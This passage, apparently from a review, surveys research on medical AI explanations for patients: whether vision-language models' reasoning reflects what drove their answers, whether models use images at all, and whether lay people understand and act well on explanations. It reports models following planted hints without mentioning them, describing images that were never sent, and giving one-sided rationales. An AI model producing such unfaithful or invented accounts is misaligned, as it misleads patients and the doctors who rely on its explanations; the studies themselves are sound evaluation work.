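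The interaction can also be negative when the two inputs repeat each other. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 67% of the time with the image alone and 83% with the accompanying text, whether or not it also had the image. The same method divides the gain of 33 percentage points over guessing (50%) into 24.5 points for the text and 8.5 for the image, with an interaction of −17. The image contained useful evidence but did not improve accuracy once the model had the text.

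When the text and the X-ray conflicted, the models mostly followed the text. Restrepo and colleagues replaced the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. Replacing the X-ray instead lowered it only to 82%, measured against the diagnosis that matched the text. Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost identically. Restrepo and colleagues call the text a radiology report in some places and a clinical history in others. If it was a report on the scan, following it was partly reasonable, because a radiologist had already interpreted the image. But a model that relies on the report provides no second reading of the scan, and a rationale about what the X-ray shows would hide that.

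Irrelevant text did less harm to the stronger models. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered accuracy from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 85% to 71% for the medical model MedGemma 1.5.

### Planted hints and edited reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Moll and colleagues did this with medical models in *Evaluating reasoning faithfulness in medical vision-language models using multimodal perturbations* (2025), which Bhowal and Mahanta summarise in *Position, Not Provenance* (2026). Moll and colleagues asked questions about chest X-rays and added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. They scored the reasoning for clinical accuracy, for crediting what had influenced the answer, and for appropriate confidence,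 and four radiologists validated the scoring. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations.

Even a model that mentions a hint may follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this on coloured shapes with four open models, using only scenes that a model had answered correctly without hints. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they first drew marks on the image that pointed to a wrong answer, then added a written hint for the same wrong answer:

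| Result in the same 50 scenes | Marks on the image | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 | 49 |
| Model chose it and mentioned no hint | 40 | 6 |

The model made more errors in the second condition, even though that condition looks much better by the usual measure of openness. Its explanations were also incomplete, since in 35 of the 49 errors it mentioned the written hint but not the marks on the image.

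In 40 of these scenes, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to give its visual evidence and mention any hints. It stopped omitting the hints but still chose the suggested wrong answer 39 times, as often as before. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, mentioned the combined hints in all 48 of its scenes and followed them in 24, so mentioning a hint doesn't show whether the model rejected it. These were small models answering simple questions, and the rates may not carry over to a medical chatbot.

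Bhowal and Mahanta tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. They changed one clinical detail in the reasoning that two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, had written about scans and X-rays. For example, an edit might change an enlarged heart to a normal one. A model that uses its reasoning should then change its answer to match.

They gave the models the edited text either as evidence in the user's question or where the model's own reasoning would normally go. The table shows how often the answer changed in the way the edit implied.

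| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text presented as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, for edits that changed the side of the body | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without changing any clinical facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. The results for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they matter to patients because confusing the two can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

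Bhowal and Mahanta's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that someone who reads such reasoning is reading what produced the answer. LLaVA-Med did not use the requested layout, so they separated its answer from its justification and put the justification first. The test shows that the model follows text placed there, but not that the text had shaped its original answer. Reasoning that does shape the answer may also have little to do with the image. When the researchers presented the edited text as evidence and replaced the image with a grey rectangle, MedGemma's answers changed more often, 68.3% of the time instead of 55.9%.

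### Models that answer without the image

A model can answer questions about pictures from the wording alone. Agrawal and colleagues measured this tendency in 2016, according to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026). Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViCoR*, attribute it to training, which adjusts a model to reduce its errors. This is usually easier to do using text than images. If the wording of a question already predicts the answer, using the image reduces the error little further, so the model learns less from the image.

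Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, gave models 203 cases in which the text and scan did not match, such as a history of knee injury with an MRI of a shoulder. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detected 35.0% of the mismatches, while GPT-4o detected 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. In a typical failure, a model diagnosed a torn knee ligament from an image of a shoulder. Those models date from 2024.

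Later models also described images nobody had sent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from 200 questions and gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in AI testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a missing skin photograph, and melanoma was among the most common answers. A patient whose photo fails to upload could therefore receive a detailed description of a melanoma she doesn't have.

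Models can decline to answer when the image is missing. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a set of stress tests from 2025, found that most models still gave a diagnosis after researchers removed the image, but that GPT-4o was the one that consistently refused or chose "Unknown".

Asadi and colleagues also found that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on standard tests without any images. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. But guessing can't explain another of their results. They trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same test. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable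 from the genuine ones. Asadi and colleagues claim that neither a test score nor written reasoning can prove that a model used the images, not that models never use them.

Swapping the image gives better evidence. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, kept the correct answers, and repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. The answer should change whenever the new X-ray differs on the finding in question, and otherwise stay the same.

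| System | Answers changed, X-ray with the opposite finding | Answers changed, X-ray with the same finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three systems used the image, but kept about half of their answers when the X-ray contradicted them. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. A model from the same family followed its own reasoning in 73.5% of Bhowal and Mahanta's cases, so a model may well follow its reasoning on one test and ignore the image on another.

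Accuracy scores alone would not have shown much of this. Across all 2,548 questions, a text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. In a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. All eight systems were open models, so the results don't show how often leading commercial chatbots ignore an X-ray.

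Better training data can increase a model's use of the image. For each training example, Gan and colleagues compared the adjustment the model would make with the real image to the one it would make with an average of all the images in its place. If the two adjustments are nearly the same, the model learns little from the image that it couldn't learn from the words. They then trained models on the 20% of examples that scored best on this measure, while also selecting for clear answers and variety. In one comparison, a model trained this way averaged 65.5% on four medical tests, compared with 62.3% when trained on all the data. A model that uses the image should do badly without it, and this model's accuracy fell by 48.9 points when they blanked the images. Models trained on other selections or on all the data lost at most 34.4 points.

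### Tests of heat maps

A heat map isn't necessarily safer than a written rationale, even though it comes from the model's own numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of its reasons should have changed completely. Some methods still produced almost the same map, including the combination of Grad-CAM and a finer method that had brought out the tiger cat's stripes. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture. Plain Grad-CAM passed the test, but this shows only that its maps depend on the network, not that they mark what produced the answer.

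Attention displays also may not show what a model relied on. Agarwal cites 2019 work showing that researchers could change a language model's attention weights without changing its predictions. More recent studies cover part of an image and check whether the model's answer changes. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding, which changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers. Blacking out an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position, changed 9.6%. The marked region therefore mattered more, but most of the correct answers stayed the same without it.

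Those answers did not necessarily come from the text. Lotfinia and colleagues ran the same test on an image-only classifier, and covering the marked region changed just 6.3% of its correct answers, so it must have found evidence elsewhere in the X-ray. A faithful heat map of this classifier might look wrong to a radiologist, and a misleading one that highlighted the expected region would look right, so only changing the input can test faithfulness.

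### Whether a patient needs faithfulness

The woman with the mole wants to know whether it is dangerous and what to do about it, and she may not care what happened inside the model. On one view, she therefore needs a true and useful account of the evidence, whether or not the model relied on it. If the mole's border really is irregular, a dermatologist can confirm that and has a reason to examine the mole, even if the model responded to something else. A second model or a person could write such an account.

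A faithful explanation may also be useless to her, for instance if the model responded to a texture that has no name. The reasons it gives may also be false. When Bhowal and Mahanta gave MedGemma the edited reasoning as evidence, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6% because it followed false statements as readily as true ones.

One reason explanations should be faithful is that users need to know whether the model's answer adds to the evidence they already have. Suppose a woman's mole has a 1% chance of being melanoma, and her father's history of melanoma doubles the odds, making the chance about 2%. Suspicious signs in the photograph would multiply the odds by nine, raising the chance to about 15%. If the model answered "Possibly melanoma" only because she had mentioned her father, its answer adds no evidence from the photograph, and the chance is still about 2%. But if its explanation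 describes an irregular border, she and her doctor will count the family history twice, once as history and once as a finding in the image.

She also needs a faithful explanation to challenge the result, because a correct description of her mole won't reveal that the model relied on a false entry in her record. Similarly, an accurate general account of credit risk wouldn't meet the EU court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied.

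An explanation can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. A model that has already answered "melanoma" can list only the signs that support that diagnosis, such as a slightly irregular border, which many harmless moles also have. To be useful, the explanation has to include the evidence against melanoma and how often harmless moles show the same signs.

The standard an explanation must meet therefore depends on what it claims. "The border of your mole is irregular" only has to be true of the mole, while "The system suspected melanoma because of the border" also has to be true of how the system reached its result. If nobody has tested whether the system relied on the border, an app should say only that the border is irregular.

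Whether the photograph affected the model's answer matters to every patient. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot show this. An app could run the question again without the photograph and compare the replies. If they match, the app has reason to warn the woman that her photograph may have added nothing to what she wrote. A match doesn't prove that the model ignored the photograph, because the text and the image may point to the same diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system that used comparisons with and without the image stopped describing missing images altogether, without losing diagnostic accuracy.

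## Whether patients understand the explanation

A faithful explanation doesn't help a patient who misreads it. Suppose the skin app correctly reports that the border of the woman's mole has a SHAP weight of 0.45. A researcher asks her to rate how well she understood this from 0 to 10, and she says 8. When he asks what the 0.45 means, she wrongly says there is a 45% chance that the border is cancerous.

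Her rating of 8 measures *felt understanding*, which is how well a person thinks she has understood, while her wrong answer measures *tested understanding*, which is what she gets right when someone checks. Felt understanding is easier to measure because the same rating scale works for any explanation, while a test has to fit the specific explanation.

A patient also has to understand both why the model gave its answer and what the answer means for her health. People can understand one well and the other poorly.

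### Charts and text for a cancer-risk calculator

In their experiment with the QCancer risk calculator, Rago and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the explanations and how well they did when tested. They showed SHAP weights as a bar chart, and occlusion weights as either a bar chart or lines of text, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". They left out a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to put its weights into words that were both accurate and manageable.

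The participants were 94 members of the public, who stood in for patients, and 69 medical students. Each read about four invented patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an occlusion explanation. Half saw the occlusion explanations as charts and half as text. All participants named the most important factor, then rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10. On a new page, they picked the correct definition of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

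| | SHAP chart | Occlusion chart | Occlusion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Felt understanding, students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Correct definition, public | about 32% | about 24% (chart and text together) | |
| Correct definition, students | about 24% | about 39% (chart and text together) | |

The percentages are conversions from the odds that Rago and colleagues report, so they are approximate.

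Members of the public felt they understood the text best. They rated their understanding of the occlusion chart no higher than that of the SHAP chart, which suggests that the format of an explanation mattered more than the method behind it. Students rated the occlusion chart and the text about the same, but only the text scored reliably higher than the SHAP chart. The experiment had no text version of SHAP, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of format from that of content. Trust differed slightly from understanding, in that the public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while students trusted the occlusion chart more.

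Results were much worse on the test of understanding. Only students shown occlusion explanations clearly did better than guessing, and the two methods did not differ significantly in either group. Yet participants had just seen the answer on the screen with the occlusion weights, which stated that each percentage showed how the risk would change if that factor returned to its baseline value. Rago and colleagues suspect the test may have been too hard, but they also think the result casts doubt on how well people understand such explanations.

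One of the wrong options described each percentage as the share of the risk due to that factor. This is a natural reading, but it can badly mislead a patient. The weights for the QCancer patient described earlier add up to more than three times her risk, so they can't be shares of it. If she reads the largest weight as a share, she will think difficulty swallowing accounts for nearly all of her risk.

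Participants did much better at naming the most important factor. 72% of the public and 86% of the students named it correctly in at least three of the four cases. Since participants could read the ranking but not the numbers, an app for patients might work better if it showed the ranking without percentages.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations they understand. Rago and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lay users preferred visual explanations to text but often misinterpreted the visual ones.

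### Charts and examples added to text

In two experiments with students at Michigan Technological University, written explanations did worse than explanations with pictures or examples, which seems to contradict the QCancer result. The students played patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated chatbot called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first gave a likely but incorrect diagnosis and eventually changed it to coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten.

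One of the experiments divided 113 students into four groups, which received either no explanation, a written rationale, a rationale with charts, or a rationale with examples of past cases. The charts showed how likely each disease was and how the symptoms pointed to it. Every week the students rated their satisfaction and trust, how accurate MediBot seemed, and how sufficient, useful and complete the explanation was.

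In the first two weeks the groups gave similar ratings on almost every measure. In the third and fourth weeks, when the diagnosis was going wrong, students with charts or examples were more satisfied than those with the rationale alone. On most measures, the rationale alone did no better than no explanation. The differences disappeared once MediBot had found the right disease.

The other experiment, with 80 students, compared weekly reasons and a probability chart with a tutorial at the start. The tutorial warned that MediBot begins with the most likely disease and can therefore be wrong in a particular case. It did not improve the students' weekly ratings, but at the end, those who had seen it reported a better understanding of MediBot's general method. The weekly explanations again helped most when the diagnosis changed.

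These results are compatible with the QCancer experiment, because the MediBot experiment added charts to text, whereas Rago and colleagues replaced a chart with text. Readers can prefer text to a chart and still prefer text with a chart to text alone.

The MediBot charts were also easier to read than the SHAP charts. Each MediBot bar showed how likely a disease was, so the longest bar marked the leading diagnosis.

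Timing may also matter. MediBot's patients had good reason to ask for an explanation because the advice they had followed stopped working, whereas nothing changed after QCancer readers saw the risk score. The woman with the mole might barely read an explanation when the app first answers "harmless", but want one badly if it answers "melanoma" a month later.

The MediBot students took no comprehension test. Their ratings show that charts and examples kept them satisfied during a setback, but they could have been satisfied even if they misread the charts.

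### What the reader already knows

An explanation may add little if the patient already knows the disease. Woodcock and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, showed 750 healthy people in the UK a video of a chatbot consultation about head pain. It ended with a diagnosis of migraine or of temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave either no reason or one of three kinds:

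- the symptoms behind the diagnosis, such as nausea and a headache that came on slowly
- a statement that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis
- a counterfactual, such as that without the nausea it would have suggested a tension headache

Participants answered 12 questions about their trust in the system, willingness to act on its advice, satisfaction and comprehension. All the answers were participants' own impressions, so the survey measured how well they felt they understood, combined with how much they trusted the system.

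The kind of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (P = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (P = 0.09) at the usual threshold of 0.05. Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease, and they recommend tailoring explanations to what each user knows.

That is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Ratings differed between the two diseases even among people who had received no explanation, so something other than the explanation must have affected them, perhaps how frightening each disease sounded. About 90% of participants considered temporal arteritis at least moderately serious, compared with 30% for migraine.

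A survey of impressions also can't show whether people noticed what an explanation left out. The figure of 8,217 means little without the number of people who had the same symptoms and a different disease. Someone could find the sentence clear, take the figure as strong evidence, and never notice that the second number is missing. *Effect of AI Explanations on Human Perceptions of Patient-Facing AI-Powered Healthcare Systems* (2021), on explanations attached to radiology reports, is also about people's perceptions, so it has the same limitation.

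### Health literacy and a test of plain language

*Health literacy* is the ability to obtain, process and understand the basic health information needed for appropriate decisions. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, Lamb (2026) cites findings that nearly half of adults struggle with written health information. Low health literacy is associated with more hospital stays, more medication errors and higher mortality.

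Developers often check whether a text is simple enough with a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "The mole is benign" has four words and five syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 1.56 + 14.75 − 15.59, or about 0.7. By this measure a first-grader could read it, although many adults don't know what "benign" means. The formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it can't show whether anyone understands them.

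Lamb combined this kind of measure with a real test. Patiently AI is an app that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite doctors' notes for a chosen audience, such as adults, teenagers or carers. Across ten invented notes, the average reading grade fell from 10.6 to 7.6, still above the sixth-grade level the American Medical Association recommends. Versions for adults improved by only 1.8 grades.

For the test, 54 people recruited online read five notes and their rewritten versions. Each person answered 11 multiple-choice or true/false questions about key facts, such as which drug the doctor had added or when the next appointment was due. They got 583 of 594 answers right, or 98.1%.

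This score doesn't show that the app improved understanding, because participants also saw the original note and nobody answered the questions from the original alone. The rewriting added almost nothing if people would have scored 97% with only the original, but it helped a lot if they would have scored 60%. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to one version or the other to measure the app's effect.

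The questions were probably also easy for these readers. Two thirds had a university education, and people who fill in online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than most patients. The participants read about invented patients, without the fear or fatigue that can come with a diagnosis. Lamb, the only author, works for the company Medcopywriter, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable.

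Even a perfect score would only show that people understood the rewritten note. Fifteen reviewers, mostly health professionals and medical writers, each checked the same ten outputs, and 19 of their 150 assessments raised a safety concern. Eight were about text that could make a serious condition sound minor, and six were about general advice that was not in the original. A patient who clearly understands a note that plays down a serious condition is worse off than one who finds the note confusing and calls the clinic.

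People scored close to 100% on questions about drugs and appointments described in a note, but close to chance on questions about what a number meant in an explanation of the QCancer model. The tests differed in difficulty, so the size of the gap can't be interpreted precisely. The contrast is still informative because patients can use what they know about drugs and appointments, while few people have any experience with occlusion weights.

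### How well models explain images to lay people

A model that rewrites a note already has the doctor's findings, but when the woman sends a photograph, the model has to work out what it shows and also explain it in plain words. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 122,789 medical images for measuring how well models do this. Each image has an expert caption and a lay caption. A language model wrote the lay captions from the expert ones, and a different vision-and-language model checked them against the images.

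In the main test, 33 models or model versions each received 5,000 images with a green box around one area and had to explain that area to a patient with no medical background. A small scoring model compared each explanation with the image and the expert caption, and rated it from 0 to 100.

| Model | Factual correctness | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
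| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 59.8 | 62.7 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.4 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 50.4 | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 24.5 | 18.9 | 23.9 |

The overall score also includes how well the explanation identified the type of image, the body part and the abnormal findings. Five of the six medical models finished in the lower half. Jang and colleagues attribute this to training on texts that experts write for each other. MedGemma-27B shows that a model with medical training can still write plainly. Stronger general models have since come out, so the scores may understate the quality of explanations patients can get now.

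The explanations were fluent, which made large differences in their accuracy hard to notice. One chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. GPT-5.5 correctly described trapped air, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top model overall, described inflammation or fluid, and MedGemma-27B suggested an infection or a tumour. All three explanations defined their medical terms in brackets and would have been easy for a patient to follow.

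The reference captions are not fully reliable either. The checking model found and corrected errors in 35% of the original expert captions, but some errors probably remain. For one abdominal scan, the reference describes pancreatic cancer, while all four models compared placed the green box at or near a kidney. All four models may have made the same mistake, but if the reference is wrong, the scoring model would have penalised correct answers.

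Two radiologists and two students without medical training also rated 100 of the benchmark's lay captions from 1 to 5. The students gave them 4.73 for understandability, and the radiologists gave them 4.02 for factual correctness. The 4.73 again measures only how well readers felt they understood the text, and it comes from just two people. The students could tell that the captions were easy to read, but not that some of the content was inaccurate.

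Models scored higher when they also received the expert caption. Claude Opus 4.7's overall score rose from 64.1 to 72.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 70.6 to 73.5, although on a smaller sample of images. Removing the image but keeping the caption changed the scores little, to 70.3 and 73.3. A hospital can therefore have a model reword the radiologist's findings instead of interpreting the scan, but the woman at home has no expert caption to give the model.

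### One finding written three ways

Rewording can also introduce errors. In one of the benchmark's caption pairs, the expert text warns of complications if a pneumothorax grows. The lay version replaces "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", so it warns about the collapsed lung getting bigger. But a pneumothorax is air around the lung, and the lung shrinks as that air builds up. A patient who reads the lay version could worry about her lung expanding, which is what happens when she recovers.

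Here is an invented example of the same kind of finding, in three versions:

| Version | What the patient receives |
|---|---|
| Expert text | Small right apical pneumothorax, 1.5 cm. No mediastinal shift. |
| Lay text | Some air has leaked into the space around the top of your right lung. The lung has pulled away from the chest wall by about 1.5 cm. The air is not pushing your heart to one side. |
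| Marked image with lay text | The same words beside the X-ray. A line traces the edge of the right lung, with the label "Your lung ends here", and shading fills the gap, with the label "Air that should not be there". A second line shows the left lung reaching the chest wall. A note explains that the right lung appears on the left of the picture. |

The expert text is brief and exact, and another doctor can act on it immediately. It contains good news, but a patient who doesn't know what "mediastinal shift" means may mistake this news for a second problem.

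The lay text lets the patient see that the news is partly good. But it uses four times as many words and leaves out the medical name, so she can't easily look up the condition or mention it to another doctor. Jang and colleagues avoid the missing name by keeping the expert term in brackets at its first mention. She still has no way to connect the words to her scan.

The marked image makes that connection, and she can compare the affected lung with the healthy one. If she knows which side hurts, she could notice shading on the wrong side. But she can't tell whether the line follows the true edge of the lung or a fold of skin, and a neat outline may make a mistake more convincing. The mole is harder to explain this way because the photograph shows no healthy mole for comparison.

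None of the three versions covers how urgent the finding is or what the patient should do next. Adding "Go to the emergency department if you become short of breath" might help her more than the outline would.

### Explanations in conversation

In a conversation, the patient can ask about whatever the explanation left out. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction*, tested 13 models on such conversations with MedImageEdu, a benchmark of 150 radiology cases. The model receives the report and the images, and is supposed to explain the report to a simulated patient with a hidden profile and decline questions about treatment decisions. When the patient needs to see something, the model can instruct a drawing tool to mark the image.

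A language model then scores the conversation and the marked images. In a check on 50 cases, its preferences matched those of radiologists 79% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between the radiologists themselves. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Language | Safety and scope | Drawing instructions | Final answer with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.790 | 0.652 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
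| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.760 | 0.442 | 0.694 | 0.626 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.728 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.869 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.436 | 0.206 | 0.085 | 0.629 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models were often better at writing fluent language than at visual grounding, which means linking the words to the right part of the image. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, wrote good final answers but often gave poor instructions about what to mark. In one such failure, the patient asked to compare two images, and the response kept all four on the screen. The conclusion doesn't hold for the strongest models. GPT-5.1 scored higher on drawing than on language, as did the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

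Safety was the weakest part of the conversation for every group of diseases, and it was GPT-5.1's lowest score. The measure covers whether a model keeps to the report and refuses to give unsupported advice, so a low score doesn't mean that every conversation contained something dangerous. But after a clear explanation, a patient may have little reason to suspect that the next sentence goes beyond the evidence.

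Angry patients were the hardest to serve. Conversations with them averaged 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.24 for anxious patients and 3.23 for confused ones, so distress in general was not the obstacle. Patients with low health literacy were slightly easier to serve than those with high literacy, and their conversations scored 0.17 points higher.

This last result is better evidence about the models' writing than about patients' understanding. Software simulating a patient with low literacy can process every medical term, even when its replies express confusion. The benchmark does reward models for using *teach-back*, in which a doctor asks the patient to repeat the explanation in her own words and then corrects any mistakes. With real patients, teach-back would test understanding during the conversation. The woman who took 0.45 to mean a 45% chance of cancer would have revealed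 her mistake when first asked to explain the number.

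## Whether lay people trust explanations and act well on them

A patient can correctly restate an explanation in her own words and still come to harm by acting on it, because the output it supports may be wrong. The earlier example, in which an app's rationale raised trust but lowered the number of right decisions, used invented numbers. Xu and colleagues ran a real experiment of this kind with photographs of moles. They posted a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

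### An experiment with 623 lay people

In spring 2024, Xu and colleagues recruited 623 adults without medical training through the website Prolific and Facebook groups. Participants first learned the A-to-E warning signs and practised on two moles. Each participant then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The photographs came from a pool of 82, divided equally between the two diagnoses and between lighter and darker skin. The classifier labelled ten of each participant's photographs correctly and two incorrectly, which is close to its usual accuracy.

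The researchers randomly assigned each participant a bare prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale. Some participants judged each mole without the AI's output, then saw it and judged again. Others saw the output from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden.

With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

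The next table shows how much each display changed accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | All moles | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written rationales had the largest effect in both directions. When the AI was wrong, they led to about 21 extra mistakes per 100 judgments.

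Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. This is true of all four displays, but partly because of how accurate people were to begin with. Someone who already judges 70% of moles correctly can gain at most 30 percentage points but can lose up to 70.

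All four displays improved overall accuracy significantly. The differences between the written rationale and the bare prediction are less certain. The p-values below are the probabilities of seeing a difference at least this large if the two displays really had the same effect, after adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics:

| Written rationale compared with bare prediction | Difference in points | p-value | Significant at 0.05? |
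|---|---|---|---|
| All moles | +2.9 | 0.102 | No |
| AI right | +4.8 | 0.183 | No |
| AI wrong | −6.5 | 0.108 | No |
| Gap between AI right and AI wrong | 34.5 instead of 23.2 | 0.032 | Yes |

The experiment therefore supports the claim that rationales made people's accuracy depend more on the AI's accuracy. A second analysis of the gap gave a similar p-value, 0.035. The experiment provides weaker evidence for the separate claims that rationales helped more when the AI was right and harmed more when it was wrong. The significant result still needs to be replicated, because Xu and colleagues made many comparisons and each person saw only two wrong outputs. Heat maps and similar images did not differ significantly from the prediction alone on any of these measures.

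When the AI made a mistake, people's confidence was also a significantly worse guide to their own accuracy with written rationales than with the other displays. A misled person who feels certain has less reason to ask a doctor than one who feels unsure.

### Why a weak rationale can still persuade

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would support a diagnosis. Written rationales could persuade people even when the dermatologists rated them poorly. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people given written rationales improved by roughly ten points more than people given heat maps or similar images.

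Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it takes less effort than the other displays and gives a complete account. Text may also change what a reader sees. After reading "irregular border", the woman with the mole might see an ordinary edge as irregular. The experiment tested neither idea directly.

People may not notice when a rationale is unfaithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a study in which users rated unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than genuine ones when they saw each explanation in isolation, as a patient at home normally would.

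Because GPT-4V, not the classifier, wrote the rationales, the experiment can't show whether a faithful account of the classifier's evidence would have misled fewer people. The instructions to GPT-4V also favoured one-sided text. They presented the diagnosis as settled, called for the reasons behind it and included the line "Only list criteria that you are certain." This left no room for doubt or evidence for the other diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have made the tone more confident.

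GPT-4V is also several generations old. A newer model might not defend a wrong diagnosis, or might defend it more skilfully, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

The setting was also artificial, because participants knew nothing about the patient's age or history and had no personal stake in the answer. The woman with the mole has to decide whether to see a doctor, not choose between two diagnoses, and she can make that decision without knowing which diagnosis is right.

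### Doctors and medical students

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care doctors, who had six years of experience on average. The doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, their first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases, and any of their choices was correct in 16.1%. The AI raised these shares by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, respectively.

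For doctors, the displays ranked in nearly the reverse of the lay order. The doctors' first choices improved by 25.8 points with a bare prediction, 21.6 with a heat map, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with a written rationale. The 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and the rationale was not significant. Wrong predictions did not significantly change the doctors' accuracy with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice.

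The doctors' low starting accuracy of 11.5% weakens that conclusion, because their scores could not fall much. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. The lay task had only two possible answers, so following a wrong output always produced a mistake.

Comparing the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence for the role of expertise. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was significantly higher among students than among doctors, by 6.7 percentage points.

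However, this measure also counts people who would have misjudged the cases the AI got wrong even without its help. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's output (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues argue that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but the definition of deference by itself produces some of the difference in accuracy.

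Written rationales did help doctors judge how reliable their own answers were. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with rationales (0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect). Doctors can check the written reasons against what they know, and Xu and colleagues think being cautious about the text made them consider the case more carefully.

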